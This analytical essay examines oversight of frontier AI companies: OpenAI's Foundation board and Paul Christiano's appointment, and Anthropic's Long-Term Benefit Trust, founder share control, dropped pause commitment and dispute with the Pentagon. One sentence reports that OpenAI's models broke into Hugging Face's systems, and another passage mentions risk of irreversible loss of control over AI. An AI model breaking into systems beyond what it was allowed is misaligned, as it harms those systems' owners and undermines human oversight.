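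Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the movement, which is better evidence of lost trust than a hostile article. One member complained on the movement's forum that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility without good grounds for trusting him, had mostly avoided criticising OpenAI in public, and had then dismissed him without warning. The same writer was unsure whether the movement should get better at politics or give it up and be more principled. Another possibility was that the movement had never had much leverage.

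Whether the seats were a mistake depends partly on what they were for. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over a laboratory that it expected to become important, and people from its circle had votes there for six years. If the purpose was to stop OpenAI in an emergency, the seats gave a false sense of security. People who might otherwise have pressed for laws or outside inspections could be reassured by the nonprofit board, but in November 2023 the board could not enforce its most important decision. The original grant looks easier to defend than the later reliance on the nonprofit structure, because in 2017 OpenAI was a small research group without a backer like Microsoft.

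### OpenAI's oversight since 2025

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which has become a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the change. At the trial, a lawyer for OpenAI said the Foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets.

The Foundation's board still formally has final authority, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics. The critics argue that the same people cannot put the mission first while also trying to raise the company's value for investors. The conflict is weaker than at an ordinary company, because the business is a public benefit corporation and need not put profit first. But it still exists, and the two directors who serve only the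 nonprofit cannot outvote the other nine.

The agreement with California required the Foundation to add one such director within a year. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, one of the two researchers who had shared a house with Karnofsky in 2017. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models from people's feedback. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre that studies whether AI models could threaten their makers.

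He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which decides whether OpenAI may release a new model, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (roughly, "OpenAI adds a well-known AI campaigner to its board"). That power is narrower than the power to dismiss the chief executive, and probably easier to use, because hundreds of employees are less likely to resign over a delayed model than over the loss of their leader. A long delay would still cost investors money, however, and put similar pressure on the committee.

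The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the jury in May that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety. He said about 200 people worked on safety there, including the preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

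Christiano joined the board during an argument over OpenAI's safety record. In July the company had said that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The *OpenAI Report Card* says the timing of his appointment looks like a public relations move. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and asked the world to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

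## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Before joining OpenAI's board, Paul Christiano helped oversee its rival Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2023 he became one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that now has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. That day, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when the company's mission and commercial interests conflict.

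Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the colleagues who left OpenAI with them designed the trust themselves, without being forced to by a union or campaign. They shared many of effective altruism's worries about AI. Anthropic traces the trust to a committee in its 2021 agreement with its first investors. Because the founders chose the trust, Anthropic's managers had less reason to resist it than the Post Office's managers, who worked to keep union nominees away from real decisions. But the founders also decided how much power the trustees would have. The trustees cannot call a strike or threaten to sell a large shareholding if the company ignores them.

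### From one director to four

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, but that status does not make its directors accountable to the people AI might harm. Most of those people have no contract with the company and no vote. The founders wanted the trust to provide that accountability.

In 2023, as it closed a round of funding, Anthropic changed its charter to create a class of stock, Class T, and issued all of it to the trust. Class T has no financial value, but its holder can elect and remove some of the directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three. The steps depended on time and on how much money the company raised, but the trust was to elect a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic phased in the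 trust's power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in what it called an experiment, and because it thought a young company works best with few people to satisfy.

The board later grew to seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an October post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director.

| Director | Background | Elected by |
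|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former official in Trump's White House | The trust, by process of elimination |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
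| Vacant | Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May 2026 | The trust |

None of the trust's four choices had led an AI safety group or was prominent in effective altruism. Like Exxon's new directors, they were mostly experienced executives. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it emphasised that he had brought more than 35 medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry.

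Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, more than four months after he left, so the trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors. If the board splits evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks the tie unless he has a conflict of interest, as he would in a vote on his own dismissal. The trustees could have restored their majority by appointing a fourth director, and their delay does not suggest that they expected a fight.

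The trustees also receive advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before its flotation"), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes a stronger power to block important decisions, but Anthropic's account mentions only notice. If that is correct, trustees who disliked a plan would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them before the board voted.

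### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. Since then, trustees have elected their successors for one-year terms, though Anthropic says they do this "in consultation with" the company.

| Trustee | Main position | Ties to effective altruism or AI safety | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular in the movement | Chair |
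| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | GiveWell has recommended its programmes | Left |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | His organisation housed several of the movement's main projects | Left |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | AI safety researcher, former adviser to Open Philanthropy | Left |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND | Once worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks | Left |
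| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | None prominent | Trustee |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | None prominent | Left to become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve | None prominent | Trustee |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | None prominent | Trustee |

These ties do not prove membership in the movement, since a person can run a charity that GiveWell recommends without calling herself an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei, who has ties to Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Robinson's connection is the hardest to dispute, because he ran one of the movement's central organisations.

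The movement's presence among the trustees has shrunk a lot. All five of the first trustees had some link to it or to research on catastrophic risks, but only Shah remains. Christiano left for the US government's new AI Safety Institute, and Matheny left over a possible conflict of interest. Later trustees have backgrounds in law, national security, economics and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust now looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

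That may be deliberate. A former head of the central bank has some experience of resisting pressure from markets and politicians, and Anthropic said it valued Fontaine's experience as AI became more important to national security. But such trustees may find it harder to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous, and may depend more on the company's researchers.

### No stock, but perhaps a job

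Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly. A trustee with money in an index fund might now own a few shares indirectly, but too few to matter. The rule removes the financial incentive that Kathryn Fuller had at Alcoa, which paid half of her director's fees in stock.

The ban on stock does not stop the company from hiring a trustee. Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he had been lenient in the hope of a job, and his expertise in law and international affairs suited the post. Still, a trustee who might later want to work for Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its founders. Requiring trustees to wait a few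 years before joining the company would help.

Stubbs had a much weaker connection. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) notes that he had helped the university get access to several companies' AI models, including Claude. That made him an adviser to an Anthropic customer and gave him no obvious reason to be lenient with the company.

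### The founders keep 50.1 per cent

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, published on 26 October 2026, created another special share, Class F. This single share belongs to a company owned by seven of the founders and carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything stockholders decide, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. The public gets the remaining 49.9 per cent, however many shares it buys. The seven founders do not include Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

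The seven also own ordinary shares, about 240 million each. Their combined 1.68 billion shares are about 10 per cent of the company, since 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of these shares, and Class F lets them do so without losing control. If most of them cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days.

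After that, the trust would have the most power on the board. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so an investor who disliked the company's policy could not replace all of them at one meeting. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the trust's power already makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules. Such companies need not have an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic's includes Daniela Amodei.

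For now, the founders have more power over the trust than these arrangements suggest. Provisions that Anthropic calls "failsafe" let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained seats. Amazon and Google, two of the biggest investors, hold stock without ordinary votes, so they probably can't vote on such changes. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

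Suppose a change needed 75 per cent of all votes and the founders' special share counted. That share would supply 50.1 per cent, so the founders would need another 24.9 per cent, which is half of the public's 49.9 per cent. If the threshold were 85 per cent, they would need 70 per cent of the public's votes. Employees' shares and the founders' other shares could provide much of the remainder in either case.

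The trust agreement and a separate voting agreement were both still secret in early October, when loops pointed out that the voting agreement might even require the trust to elect directors in certain ways. Anthropic could have resolved the question by publishing both agreements. It had asked people to rely on the trust for three years without letting them read its terms.

One argument for letting stockholders overrule trustees comes from the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to guard its social mission after Unilever bought it. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments between them. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". Anthropic's failsafe reduces that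 danger. But trustees whom the founders and staff can overrule will find it hardest to restrain them when the two groups agree, as OpenAI's chief executive and staff did in November 2023.

### What the trust has restrained

The trust has chosen directors and new trustees, but nobody outside the company has been able to identify a model it delayed or a deal it stopped. Anthropic never expected it to interfere in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The company said the trust could, for example, make sure leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and protect those models from foreign governments' hackers before trying to be first to market.

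It may have done some of this in private. Two of its directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, which gives them a regular chance to question executives about dangerous models. The founders also say they want much the same restraint, so they may seldom propose anything the trustees would reject. In that case, the trust's value will become clear only when the founders want to take a risk that the trustees consider unacceptable.

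The best opportunity to see a disagreement came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Those commitments dated from September 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic said the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training" if the dangers of its models outpaced its ability to protect against them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens. It also cites a critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

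Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, explained the change to Time by arguing that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. The October filing makes a similar argument. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

The argument has some force, because if the most cautious developer stops, the remaining developers are on average less cautious. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive. By 2026 pausing would have been very expensive. The company was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment, and it expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion at its flotation. It also has $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman,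 Gold and Goswami, 2026).

The trustees should have known about the decision in advance, because the 2023 policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. If Anthropic followed that rule, the trustees had a chance to object, and those who felt strongly could have tried to replace the directors they had elected. There is no public sign that they did either. They may have agreed with Kaplan, or advised against the change and been overruled, and outsiders can't tell which. A trustee could have made an objection public by resigning, but none is known to have resigned over the policy.

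This promise is the most important restraint that Anthropic is known to have given up, and the trust did not hold the company to it once its founders no longer wanted to keep it. That does not prove that the trustees were captured, since a person who cares about AI risk could honestly prefer a cautious company at the frontier to one that has stopped.

### The case for and against building at the frontier

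On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement mainly accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

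The signatures are not equally strong evidence of lost trust. Some of the signers were accelerationists, who want faster AI development and had never thought much of Anthropic's warnings. The safety researchers' signatures are stronger evidence, because many people in their field had hoped that a company with Anthropic's founders would behave differently from other AI companies. These researchers could not vote out its directors, and a public statement was one of their few ways to put pressure on it before the flotation.

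Anthropic's own filing supports the charge about self-improving AI. Mowshowitz summarises the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the filing plays down the dangers. But Anthropic does warn investors in it of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which few companies selling shares have done.

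Anthropic's answer predates the statement. The company argues that researchers need the most capable models to study their safety, and that sales pay for the research. It also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful company that takes precautions pushes its rivals to do the same. The scaling policy is a fair example, since other developers adopted versions of it. But rivals that adopted Anthropic's commitments can now also use its reasons for dropping them.

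The disagreement is about whether Anthropic does more to make its competitors careful than to speed them up. Ben Hoffman raised the same worry in 2017 about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The trust cannot settle the question, because its trustees knowingly took on the job of guiding a company that builds frontier AI. People who oppose building such systems at all now trust the movement less, and the founders' shared background makes it hard for effective altruists to say that Anthropic has nothing to do with them.

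### Attacks from Washington

Politicians have attacked the company for nearly the opposite reason. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would treat the company as a risk to the military's supply chain, and accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism to force its terms on the armed forces.

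A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By then Anthropic was also fighting the administration over export controls. In June the Commerce Department had used those controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, Lawfare reported in October. Constantin (2026) describes Cuéllar's move from the trust to the company in the context of these conflicts in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

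Hegseth made his remark during a dispute with the company, so it is weak evidence of how the public sees effective altruism. It does show that opponents can use the founders' ties to the movement to present a limit on a product as the demand of an ideological group. The trust's newer members are harder to attack in this way, but their presence did not prevent the dispute.

The refusal is also the clearest case of Anthropic making a serious sacrifice to restrain the use of its technology. The executives refused publicly on the company's behalf, and no trustee is known to have asked them to.
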